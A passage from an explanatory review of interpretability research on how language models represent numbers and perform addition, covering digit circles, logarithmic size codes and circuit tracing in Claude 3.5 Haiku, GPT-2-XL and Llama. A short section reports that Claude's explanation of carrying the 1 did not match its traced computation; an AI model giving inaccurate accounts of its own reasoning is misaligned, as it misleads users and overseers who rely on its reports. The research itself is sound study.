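on a circle. The probes learned from 1,800 numbers, and the researchers tested them on 200 others. In base 10 they recovered every digit of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. In base 5 the figures were 67 and 72 per cent, and in the other bases from 2 to 14 they were never above 16. The result for Llama is the more surprising one, because Llama has a single token for 375 and never receives its digits separately, whereas Mistral has a token for each digit.

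When Levy and Geva used probes to place the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions, the probes were right at most about 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring positions on such a circle are less than a fifth of a degree apart, so this failure rules out only a very precise code on one large circle, though Levy and Geva take it as evidence that the models do not store the value directly. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used probes that combine many waves with different periods. Across six models, these probes recovered the exact value of numbers from 0 to 999 more than 90 per cent of the time in most of the cases tested, including for numbers the probes had not been trained on. A model can therefore contain enough information to identify a number exactly without storing its value as one quantity.

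Interventions give better evidence for separate digits. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit, modulo 10. Moving the tens digit, for example, should change the answer from 375 to 325. The model output exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and something close to it in about half. Pushing the activity along a line towards the target value gave the exact number in less than 1 per cent of cases. The digit circles influence the answer, but the low success rate means they may not be the only code in use, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

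*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) reports a simpler intervention. Mistral 7B correctly adds 5678 and 1234 to get 6912. When the researchers replaced the activity at the token "7" with activity from a run in which the first number was 9999, the answer became 6932, as if the first number had been 5698. The model apparently used only the digit from that token. A much larger change might have been expected, because a probe can read the value of the number up to that point, 567, from the original activity there.

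Both the helix and the digit circles include a circle for the last digit, but they represent the tens differently. If the tens digit has its own circle, 36 and 39 share a position on it and 40 is at the next one. On the helix's circle with period 100, every step from 36 to 40 is the same size. The probes only have to find the nearest digit, so their high accuracy is compatible with either arrangement. A model could also have both.

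### Waves that carry no usable digits

The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in almost every language model researchers have examined. Štefánik and colleagues compared eight models from three families and found that the same 63 frequencies were the strongest in all of them. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found an exception in OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors show little of the pattern.

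Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that such waves don't prove a model has learned about digits. They trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. One was a transformer, the design that most current language models use, and another was an LSTM, an older design. The LSTM's number vectors had a stronger wave with period 10 than the transformer's. Yet a simple probe found a number's last digit from the transformer's vectors about 87 per cent of the time, and did no better than guessing with the LSTM's.

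Fu and colleagues found the same waves in how often each number occurs in the training text. These counts also had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. They then replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn to keep these frequencies. A transformer trained on the result still developed the waves, but its vectors no longer contained usable digits.

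A wave with period 10 means that the average vector of numbers ending in 6 differs from the average vector of numbers ending in 7. A probe can read the last digit only if the vectors within each group are also close together. If the vectors for 6, 16, 26 and so on are widely scattered, the groups can overlap even when their averages are far apart. Fu and colleagues prove that a wave is necessary but not sufficient for a simple probe to work.

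This weakens any claim about digits that depends only on a Fourier transform. It doesn't undermine the evidence for the helix in GPT-J, because researchers changed the model's answers by inserting the pattern into it.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and spanned several tokens, usable digit codes appeared every time. When every number and sum fitted into a single token, what the network learned depended on the training method and the random starting point. In base 15, the codes had periods 3, 5 and 15 instead. Digit codes seem to come from the notation and how the tokenizer splits numbers, so models with different tokenizers may also fail on different sums.

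### Linear or logarithmic size

Two papers that seem to reach opposite conclusions started a dispute about whether models encode a number's size on a linear scale or a logarithmic one, as human number sense is often described.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argue that models space numbers on something close to the human scale. They took numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, recorded the vectors that six models produced for them, and found the direction in which these vectors varied most. Then they estimated β, the ratio of each gap along this direction to the one before it. β would be 10 on an even scale, where each gap is ten times the last, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal. The estimates were 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B, 0.83 for Llama-2-7B, 1.05 for Mistral-7B and 1.33 for a Llama-3.2 model with 1 billion weights. When they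 instead looked for the direction that best matched the numbers' true values, β ranged from 1.15 to nearly 15. They think this second method distorts the spacing because it fits the direction to the true values.

Each group of numbers they tested is one digit longer than the last, so a model that encoded only a number's length would appear to use a logarithmic scale. They therefore repeated the analysis with random letter strings of the same lengths. In Llama-2-7B, the numbers were in almost perfect order (a rank correlation of 0.97), while the letter strings were much less ordered (0.45). In Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.96 for numbers and 0.89 for letter strings, so length may account for much of the order there.

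Models treat numbers partly as strings. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The answers fitted a blend of logarithmic distance and edit distance, which is the number of characters to change, add or remove to turn one string into the other. By edit distance, 36 is as close to 96 as to 37, while 99 and 100 are three edits apart. Stating in the prompt that these were numbers reduced the influence of edit distance but did not eliminate it.

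Zhu and colleagues concluded that models encode numbers linearly. They gave addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits to two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, and trained probes to read the numbers from the residual stream. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true values, and more complex probes did no better than simple ones. But fewer than half of the predictions were within 1 per cent of the true value. In the first layer, the probe gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length, and only later layers separated them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a rough estimate based on length and then refines it.

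"Linear" can mean that numbers are evenly spaced, or that a probe can read them with a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Zhu and colleagues show the second. They trained their probes to predict log₂(x) rather than x because the numbers covered such a wide range. One would expect such probes to work if the model used a logarithmic scale, so the two papers conflict much less than their titles suggest.

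### Distances between numbers

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to settle the dispute with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical quantities. Cacioli, an independent researcher, preregistered the work, fixing the hypotheses, analyses and success criteria before collecting any data. The study mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as an exploratory check.

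The models read 26 values between 1 and 1,000, each in five sentences such as "The number 36 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged the vectors over the five sentences and measured the distance between every pair of values, 325 pairs in all. The next step was to see which of two formulas predicted these distances better:

d = a + b · |n₁ − n₂|  or  d = a + b · |log n₁ − log n₂|

where d is the distance between the vectors for n₁ and n₂, and a and b are fitted constants.

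The logarithmic formula fit better than the linear one in all 16 later layers of both models, with two different measures of distance. In the best layers of Llama, it explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for the linear formula. In most of Qwen's later layers, the logarithmic formula explained no more than about 54 per cent. It explained 73 per cent in the final layer, but Cacioli suspects that figure is an artefact. A version of Llama without instruction training had the same pattern, so the geometry must come from the initial training on text.

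Cacioli also tested whether the number of digits could explain the result. Digit count accounted for 8 to 15 per cent of the variation in distances, too little to produce the pattern by itself, while the logarithm of the value accounted for 55 to 63 per cent.

Cacioli suggests that models may develop such a scale because of how often people write different numbers. Among six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a collection of web documents, the frequency of n was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.77, so a number ten times as large appeared about one sixth as often. Efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, holds that a system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely than rare ones. For frequencies close to 1/n, the best scale is roughly logarithmic. The models are consistent with this theory, but nobody has trained one on text with different number frequencies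 to see whether its scale changes.

Cacioli explains the dispute by arguing that distances follow the logarithm over the whole range, while simple probes succeed because the curve is nearly straight over short stretches. This doesn't explain why Kantamneni and Tegmark found a nearly straight line from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, since a logarithm is far from straight over that range. They looked at the first layer of an older model, which may be part of the reason. They also found that the full distance between two vectors, including the circles, grows more and more slowly as the numbers get further apart. A line and several circles can together produce distances that level off, even if the line itself is evenly spaced. Cacioli acknowledges that the method identifies a pattern of distances but not the code that produces it.

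These results are not evidence against the digit circles either. Cacioli planned to look for repeating waves only if the smooth formulas fitted badly, and they never did. Even if Cacioli had looked, the experiment would have been unlikely to find a code for last digits. Sixteen of the 26 values are multiples of ten, which all have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and each other last digit appears only once or twice.

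### Comparing quantities

A logarithmic scale inside a model might have no effect on its answers. An obvious test, asking the model which of two numbers is larger, is not very informative. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 was too certain of the right answer for the distance between the two numbers to have a visible effect. Llama and Qwen were each right 99.9 per cent of the time in Cacioli's comparisons of ordinary numerals.

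Cacioli therefore used 1,500 questions that mixed formats, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. The larger quantity was 1.05 to 3 times the smaller.

| Model | Correct | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not given |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

The estimates for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25 given by Cacioli, but their intervals are too wide to show much about how precise either model is. There is stronger evidence that accuracy depends on the ratio at all, with p-values of 0.006 and 0.001. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities.

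Even Llama's results don't look very human in detail. By the formula for human comparisons, someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 should be right about 57 per cent of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and more than 99 per cent at a ratio of 3. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75 to 89 per cent over the same range, so it did better than such a person on close pairs and worse on easy ones. Its errors at a ratio of 3 may come from misreading expressions like "three dozen", since an imprecise sense of size is unlikely to cause errors on pairs so far apart.

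Mistral scored exactly 50 per cent on comparisons of ordinary numerals because it chose answers by their position. But in a later experiment by Cacioli, both Llama and Mistral compared numerals almost perfectly. Mistral's poor performance in the first test may therefore have had more to do with the prompt than with its ability to compare numbers.

Cacioli ran the same tests with durations and distances. Both main models had logarithmic geometry for these as well, but their accuracy was between 47 and 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The models may have failed because they couldn't convert units, which is again a simpler explanation than a failure to use the geometry. The questions mixed units, so a model might have to compare a year with 200 days, and the models' vectors for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not close together. The preregistration required a single-unit version of the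 test in this event, but Cacioli did not run it.

### Where the size code affects the answer

Cacioli also used a probe to find the direction in which the vectors for larger numbers differ from those for smaller ones, and steered the models along it during 200 mixed-format comparisons. As a control, Cacioli steered them along ten random directions.

In layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is comparatively weak, the size direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about 4.1 times as much as a random direction. In layer 23, where the pattern is clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. For Mistral the ratios were 2.9 and 2.3, a much smaller difference. This suggests that the comparison does not take place where the logarithmic pattern is clearest.

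That conclusion is tentative for several reasons. The preregistered version of this experiment used numerals and failed because the models were almost always right, leaving little room for their answers to change. The paper reports the effect in layer 23 as 0.001 in one place and 0.011 in another. The probe had only 26 values to fit in 4,096 dimensions, so it fitted the data perfectly in every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. Pushing along a single line can also miss a code that later layers use in a more complicated way.

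For addition, the size code seems to matter in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activity towards larger numbers in layers 14 to 19, out of 32, and the answer increased in 73 per cent of cases. The control was crude, and the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. In a more precise intervention, Štefánik and colleagues took multiplications and divisions that a model got wrong and moved its activity towards the wave pattern of the right answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of the errors in multiplication and 42 per cent in division. The result shows that the pattern can affect the output, but not that a blurred pattern caused the errors, because they had to supply the right answer and chose the best strength for each setting.

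### The same number in different tasks

A direction that represents size in one kind of sentence may not do so in another. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9 in four models, from the early BERT and GPT-2 to a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics. The researchers placed each number in sentences that called for different operations, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity and "The number after two is three" for order.

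The vectors for a number changed considerably from task to task. In the mathematical Qwen model, the main directions of variation in one task usually explained less than 20 per cent of the variation in another. But the arrangement of the numbers relative to each other stayed much the same. A linear transformation could map the vectors from most tasks onto one another, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90, though such correlations can easily be high when there are few data points and many dimensions. The stronger evidence is that after Hu and colleagues rotated and rescaled the arrangements to match, the remaining mismatch averaged 0.010, compared with at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers.

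They also found that size and parity are nearly independent in this model. The direction from odd to even was 88.8 degrees from the direction of increasing size, so changing one should barely affect the other. The angle between the directions for primality and size was 68.8 degrees, which makes sense because primes become rarer as numbers grow.

Numbers written in digits and in words occupied different regions but had similar arrangements. This fits Levy and Geva's finding that their digit probes, trained only on numerals, also worked to some extent on number words. If the digit codes carry over to words as well as the size code does, that would count against the fourth prediction, that a change of notation harms exact digits more than size. However, neither experiment compared how well the two codes carry over.

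The shift between tasks is a practical problem for anyone who wants to predict errors. Štefánik and colleagues trained some probes on arithmetic prompts and others on ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. The probes trained on ordinary sentences worked in both settings, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. A developer who studied a model only on prompts like "36+59=" could easily misread its activity when a sum appears in an email.

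### Does imprecision grow with size?

The first prediction is that the noise in a model's estimates grows in proportion to the number. Hu and colleagues found several signs of a human-like scale. The vectors of two numbers were more similar when the numbers were close together or had a ratio near 1, and in BERT also when both were large. Hu and colleagues use this similarity as a stand-in for the time a person needs to compare two numbers. But a model takes no longer to compare 8 with 9 than 1 with 9, and similar vectors don't have to cause errors if later layers can still separate them.

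The logarithmic distances that Cacioli measured have the same limitation. They come from averages over five sentences, which show where a model places each number but not how much that position varies. Errors grow as Weber's law requires if the variation is the same everywhere on a logarithmic scale, but they may not if it is smaller for large numbers. A separate preregistered test of whether precision declines with size succeeded for numbers in Llama but failed in Mistral and, later, in Qwen. That test also used distances between neighbouring values, so it doesn't show how much each position varies.

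Models' answers to questions written in ordinary digits contradict the prediction. Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B compare pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. It made errors on 6 per cent of pairs when that digit was the units, 3 per cent when it was the tens, and 8 per cent when it was the hundreds. A person relying on estimates, with a Weber fraction of 0.12, would have to guess whether 525 or 526 is larger but would almost never confuse 525 with 825.

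The digit codes are a likely reason. A person who estimates has only a sense of size, but a model that reads 525 and 526 can also compare the digits, which are equally distinct however large the number is. Levy and Geva make a similar point about noise. An error of 1 per cent turns 120 into 121 if the model stores the value as a single quantity, but is too small to change any digit if the digits are stored separately. A model could therefore have a human sense of size and show no sign of it as long as its digit codes work. If so, the human pattern should appear mainly when the digits are of little use, as with "three dozen", and Llama and Qwen did show a ratio effect there.

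To test the prediction properly for addition, researchers would have to switch off the digit codes in one model and measure how widely its estimates of the sum scatter when the sum is near 100 and when it is near 1,000. None of these experiments did so.

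## Two parallel pathways in two-digit addition

Researchers have tested the predictions about separability and error type by disrupting a model's computation of either the size or the last digit of a sum. This is a more direct test than studies of stored numbers can provide, but it first required finding which parts of the model handle each. The most detailed account, of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, comes from two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model computes the sum and tested their findings, and Lindsey and colleagues looked at where else the model uses the same features.

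### Drawing a feature on a grid

Ameisen and colleagues gave the model 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. (Haiku does not need the word "calc", but a smaller 18-layer model they also studied does much better with it.) They then plotted each feature's activity on a grid called an operand plot, with a on one axis and b on the other.

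The pattern on the grid shows what a feature responds to. Perfectly clean features would look like this:

| Feature responds when | Pattern on the grid | Squares filled, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| the second number ends in 9 | ten parallel stripes | 1,000 |
| the first ends in 6 and the second in 9 | evenly spaced single squares | 100 |
| both are within 5 of given values, such as 36 and 60 | one square patch | 121 |
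| the sum ends in 5 | twenty diagonal lines | 1,000 |
| the sum is within 5 of 92 | one diagonal band | 1,023 |

The grid covers every two-digit addition problem, so it fully describes the feature's behavior on them. Examples from ordinary text are less reliable. The researchers at first used such examples to interpret a "6 plus 9" feature and thought it represented "the sum ends in 5", because of the numbers that followed it. The two kinds of feature look clearly different on the grid.

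### From 36 and 59 to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 starts with features for each number's last digit, exact value and rough size. These features feed three paths.

The ones-digit pathway runs from "ends in 9" to "add something ending in 9", then to a lookup-table feature for "6 plus 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5". A low-precision path runs from "add something near 57" to a lookup-table feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to "the sum is near 92". A third path represents size with moderate precision, and it and the low-precision path together make up the magnitude pathway. Near the end, features for "the sum ends in 95" combine input from both pathways, and the model outputs 95.

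The numbers in the labels don't have to add up exactly, because each feature responds to a range of numbers. The range for "near 57" includes 59, and the range for "near 92" includes 95. There is no separate step for carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, as there is when a person adds on paper. The rough sum already includes the carry, since numbers near 36 and near 60 add up to something in the nineties, whereas adding only the tens digits of 36 and 59 would give 80.

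To see whether the pattern extends beyond this prompt, Ameisen and colleagues examined the direct connections between all features active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts. Most of the connections made sense. Features for single numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for properties of the sum, such as "ends in 5", which receives input from "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". Some lookup-table features also affect the answer directly. The "6 plus 9" feature, for instance, raises the score of every answer ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

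### Why there is a lookup step

It may seem wasteful to have a separate feature for 6 plus 9 when the model needs to know only that the sum ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues explain this with a constraint on what a feature can do in one step. If a feature receives information about the two numbers separately, its total input for a + b is

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + k

where u(a) is the contribution of the first number, v(b) that of the second, and k a constant. The feature is active when f is above zero. Now consider four small sums:

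f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

The two sides are equal because each contains u(1), u(2), v(3), v(4) and 2k. A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, after the shape the four problems form on the grid.

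A feature for one pair of digits avoids the problem. Suppose u is 1 when the first number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, v is 1 when the second ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, and k is −1.5. Then u + v + k is above zero only when both conditions hold. A later feature for "ends in 5" can add the outputs of several such features, each of which depends on both numbers.

The constraint also means that a feature that responds to both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 in one step must respond to 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Lindsey and colleagues describe their "6 plus 9" feature as responding to the numbers in either order, so it probably builds on earlier combinations, or else its label slightly oversimplifies what it responds to.

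The magnitude pathway needs a lookup step for the same reason. A one-step feature can respond to every sum above 90, but it can't respond only to sums near 92. If it responds to both 40 + 52 and 52 + 40, it must also respond to 40 + 40 or 52 + 52, and those sums, 80 and 104, are not near 92.

This derivation assumes that a feature adds its inputs, so it does not apply to Meta's Llama models, whose neurons multiply two such totals together. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. These neurons form clusters that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neurons in a cluster together indicate where the sum lies in its cycle. This is closer to adding on the circles of the helix than to looking up pairs of digits. Lookup-table features may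 therefore occur only in some model designs.

### Suppressing one pathway at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. When they suppressed "ends in 6", activity fell along the whole ones-digit pathway, but the magnitude pathway, including "the sum is near 92", remained mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98.

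The last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits, and one match in two attempts is too little evidence for a rule. Both answers had the wrong last digit but were about the right size, which is a more reliable result.

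Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number reduced activity along the low-precision path and in the features for the size of the sum, but did not affect the ones-digit pathway. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" lookup feature made the model spread its probability over answers within a range of 5. Suppressing the late feature for "the sum ends in 95" spread the probability more widely.

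Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Lindsey and colleagues hold features fixed within the layers where they intervene, so some effects on other features agree with the graph automatically. They also usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. They consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence, which here means the 98, the 91 and the spread of answers.

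### The same features in other kinds of text

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model was about to predict that an observation ended at minute 45. That observation had begun at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was also active in a table of steadily rising costs and in academic references.

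One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model correctly predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The graph for this prediction contains five features from the ordinary addition prompts, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence for the lookup step than the 98 above, because the researchers inserted a specific feature and got the last digit it should produce.

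The model can also use a sum without outputting it. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it outputs 27. The features for 4 plus 5 push towards the answer 9, but other features that respond to the type of expression lead later steps to use the 9 as an intermediate result.

Llama reuses its addition neurons in a similar way. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching activity from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, which made the model output 14. They repeated this with month questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". In 63 per cent of these cases, the model output the correct sum after patching, so the mistake came in the conversion to a month. Someone who understood only the addition mechanism could not have predicted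 these errors.

### The model's account of its own method

Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 to get 95 is false. Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for the conversation in which the user asked for a one-word answer, and found the same kinds of input, lookup-table and sum features as in the bare prompt. The explanation is partly right, because the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but the graph contains no step in which it carries a 1 and adds 3, 5 and 1.

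The graph is incomplete, so the model might also carry by a route that the method missed. Even so, the features in the graph clearly influence the answer, and the model's explanation doesn't mention an estimate. That makes the explanation a poor starting point for predicting errors. A model with a damaged ones-digit pathway gets something like 98, rather than the 85 that a person gets by forgetting to carry.

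### Slow and fast waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues had already described a similar split in different terms in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They trained GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 per cent of new problems right. They phrased the problems in words, such as "Put together 15 and 93".

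Predictions decoded from the activity of layers 20 to 30 were rarely exact but often within 10 of the right answer. Each attention and MLP block raised or lowered the score of every possible answer from 0 to 520, and these changes can be broken down into waves. A slow wave raises the scores of a broad range of numbers around the right answer, while a fast wave with a period of 2 raises the scores of all the even numbers or all the odd ones. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves were enough to single out 108.

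Zhou and colleagues next filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones. They counted waves with a period below about 10.4 as fast, which included the waves for the last digit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.9 | 99.1 | 35.9 |
| Fast | 27.1 | 78.4 | 98.1 |

Removing slow waves from the MLPs led to answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing fast waves from attention led to errors smaller than 6.

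Without the fast waves, the model's answers are correct 27.1 per cent of the time. If its errors follow a bell curve and it answers with the nearest whole number, this accuracy suggests a typical error of about 1.5. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.12 who added two numbers near 130 would typically be off by about 22. The model's estimate is therefore much more precise than that person's, though less precise than the model's exact answers.

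A version of GPT-2-XL trained on addition without first learning from text developed no prominent fast waves. It still got 94.4 per cent of sums right, and many of its errors were off by one. A network can therefore give exact answers most of the time using only a very fine estimate, so high accuracy on small sums does not prove that a model has a separate pathway for the last digit.

Zhou and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers both find a division between size and last digit, but they differ on which parts of the model are involved. In GPT-2-XL, the MLPs mainly supply the size, and attention supplies most of the information that determines the last digit. In Haiku, the lookup for 6 plus 9 is one of the features that stand in for the MLPs, and the Llama neurons for cycles of 2, 5 and 10 are also in the MLPs. Both findings may be correct, because the models differ in design and training,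 but a pathway's location in one model does not reliably indicate its location in another.

### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, describe addition without an approximate pathway. On their account, separate groups of MLP neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds in parallel. They studied two Llama 3 models and OLMo 2 7B, all of which write a three-digit answer as a single token.

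The researchers scored each neuron by how well its activity distinguished between different additions at one digit position. Neurons with high scores for the units, for example, formed the units circuit. They then patched one circuit at a time from one sum into another. For 347 + 231 = 578, inserting the units circuit's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 should give 573. They report how often such a swap changed the model's answer to exactly the intended one, in per cent:

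| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

These figures are for the best of several thresholds for including a neuron in a circuit. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer belong to a circuit on average, so a swap changes many neurons at once. The circuits are not fully independent either. Swapping the units in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised the probability that the units and tens would change together by 11 points.

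The main experiments used only sums without carries, in which each column can be solved alone. A further test swapped in a units circuit from a sum with a carry. The original sum was again 347 + 231 = 578, and the units circuit came from 347 + 415 = 762. If that circuit also passed on the carry, the answer would be 582. The model tended to give answers like 572, so the carry seems to come from somewhere else.

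Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are parts of digit circuits. They found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit and one for even results in the units circuit. But the first neuron could just as well belong to a magnitude pathway, because the hundreds digit of a three-digit number is a rough estimate of its size. The two accounts therefore differ mainly about the tens digit.

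### Telling the accounts apart

The answers 98 and 91 fit both accounts, because they are close to 95, as a magnitude pathway requires, and keep its tens digit, as a tens circuit requires. A sum just above a multiple of ten would better distinguish the two. For example, if a researcher changed the last digit of the answer to 36 + 55 from 1 to 8, a magnitude pathway should favour 88, which is 3 away from the correct answer of 91, while a separate tens circuit should give 98.

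The carry test by Baeumel and colleagues is similar to this experiment. In their example, 582 is closer than 572 to the original answer, 578. Over all possible swaps of this kind, each candidate is the closer one equally often, so an estimate of size should produce answers like 582 about as often as answers like 572. Llama 3 8B clearly produces answers like 572 more often, which is evidence that it has a tens circuit. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported separately on the swaps in which the carried answer was closer.

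The activity of single neurons and features can help too. A feature for sums near 92 should respond similarly to 89 and 91, but a neuron for the tens digit should respond very differently to them. Haiku appears to have both kinds. Ameisen and colleagues found features for sums near 92 and for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95.

The timing of the answer is less decisive evidence. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, converted the activity of each layer of GPT-NeoX-20B into predictions. On sums of up to 520, the predictions came much closer to the right size in layer 28, but the exact answer began to emerge only around layers 35 to 40. This pattern would appear if later layers refined an estimate, but also if the model settled the hundreds digit before the others.

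Successful swaps also need a second check, which is whether removing the component reduces accuracy. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that appears to control the carry in two-digit sums, since changing it raises or lowers the answer by ten. But when they removed the small subspace containing this direction, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They explain that the search had combined two unrelated directions, one that differs between sums with and without a carry and one that shifts the answer by ten. They acknowledge that the model may also have compensated for the loss. The same doubt applies to swaps like those for the digit circuits. The filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL are stronger on this point because they removed the waves.

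Probes for the last digit of a sum have a related weakness, because they may compute that digit themselves from the digits of the two numbers. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, compared prompts that differed in a single word or digit and found a trace of every change at the end of the prompt, even when the change was to a colour in an irrelevant sentence. Merin's remedy is to change the operation and keep the numbers. A feature that represents "the sum ends in 5" should be active for 59 + 36 but not for 59 − 36.

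### How faithful the tracing is

Ameisen and colleagues published a detailed circuit for one sum. Their wider analysis of 10,000 prompts left out connections that run through attention. The substitute model for Haiku had 30 million features but still reproduced the MLPs' activity with an error of 21.7 per cent. To check how well the traced version predicts the original, the team made the same small changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, so the circuit graph is more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of them.

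The researchers also grouped features by hand, for example into an "ends in 6" group, because no automatic method was good enough. They chose the groups before measuring the effects of suppressing them, but the boundary between the pathways might have been different if they had grouped the features differently.

The substitute may also make a computation look more like a lookup table than it is. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the same method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The task was to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research had identified neurons in GPT-2 Small that favour later years over earlier ones. The traced features included some for large numbers and one for parity, but another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a table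 than a general comparison. The test was small, since Goodfire selected its features with a single prompt and chose by hand which ones to present. Still, this result and the multiplying neurons in Llama are reasons to trust the separation of size and last digit more than the exact form of the steps between them.

### Separability and error type

In Haiku, each route survives damage to the other, as predicted. Suppressing the last-digit route left the size of the sum mostly intact, and suppressing the size route left the last digit intact. The prediction also holds in GPT-2-XL, where it was tested by a different method. The digit circuits are also largely separable, although they divide the sum into three parts instead of two.

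The comparison with patients is imperfect because the researchers chose what to damage by its function, whereas stroke damage is not targeted. The model's exact route also depends on the estimate in a way that LEC's did not. She could still add single digits, probably from memory, but GPT-2-XL without slow waves was right less than 6 per cent of the time, because a model that keeps only the last digit can't complete the sum.

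The types of error also mostly support the two-pathway account. Damaging the pathway for the last digit should produce near misses, and it did in both models. In Llama, removing just two neurons that respond to parity shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Damaging the pathway for size should produce answers that are far off but end in the right digit, and it did in GPT-2-XL.

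Human number sense does not explain the confident 98. A person who has only an estimate left should waver between several numbers near 95. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature had that effect on Haiku, but suppressing "ends in 6" made it settle on one wrong digit. A damaged exact route can apparently still produce an exact but wrong answer.

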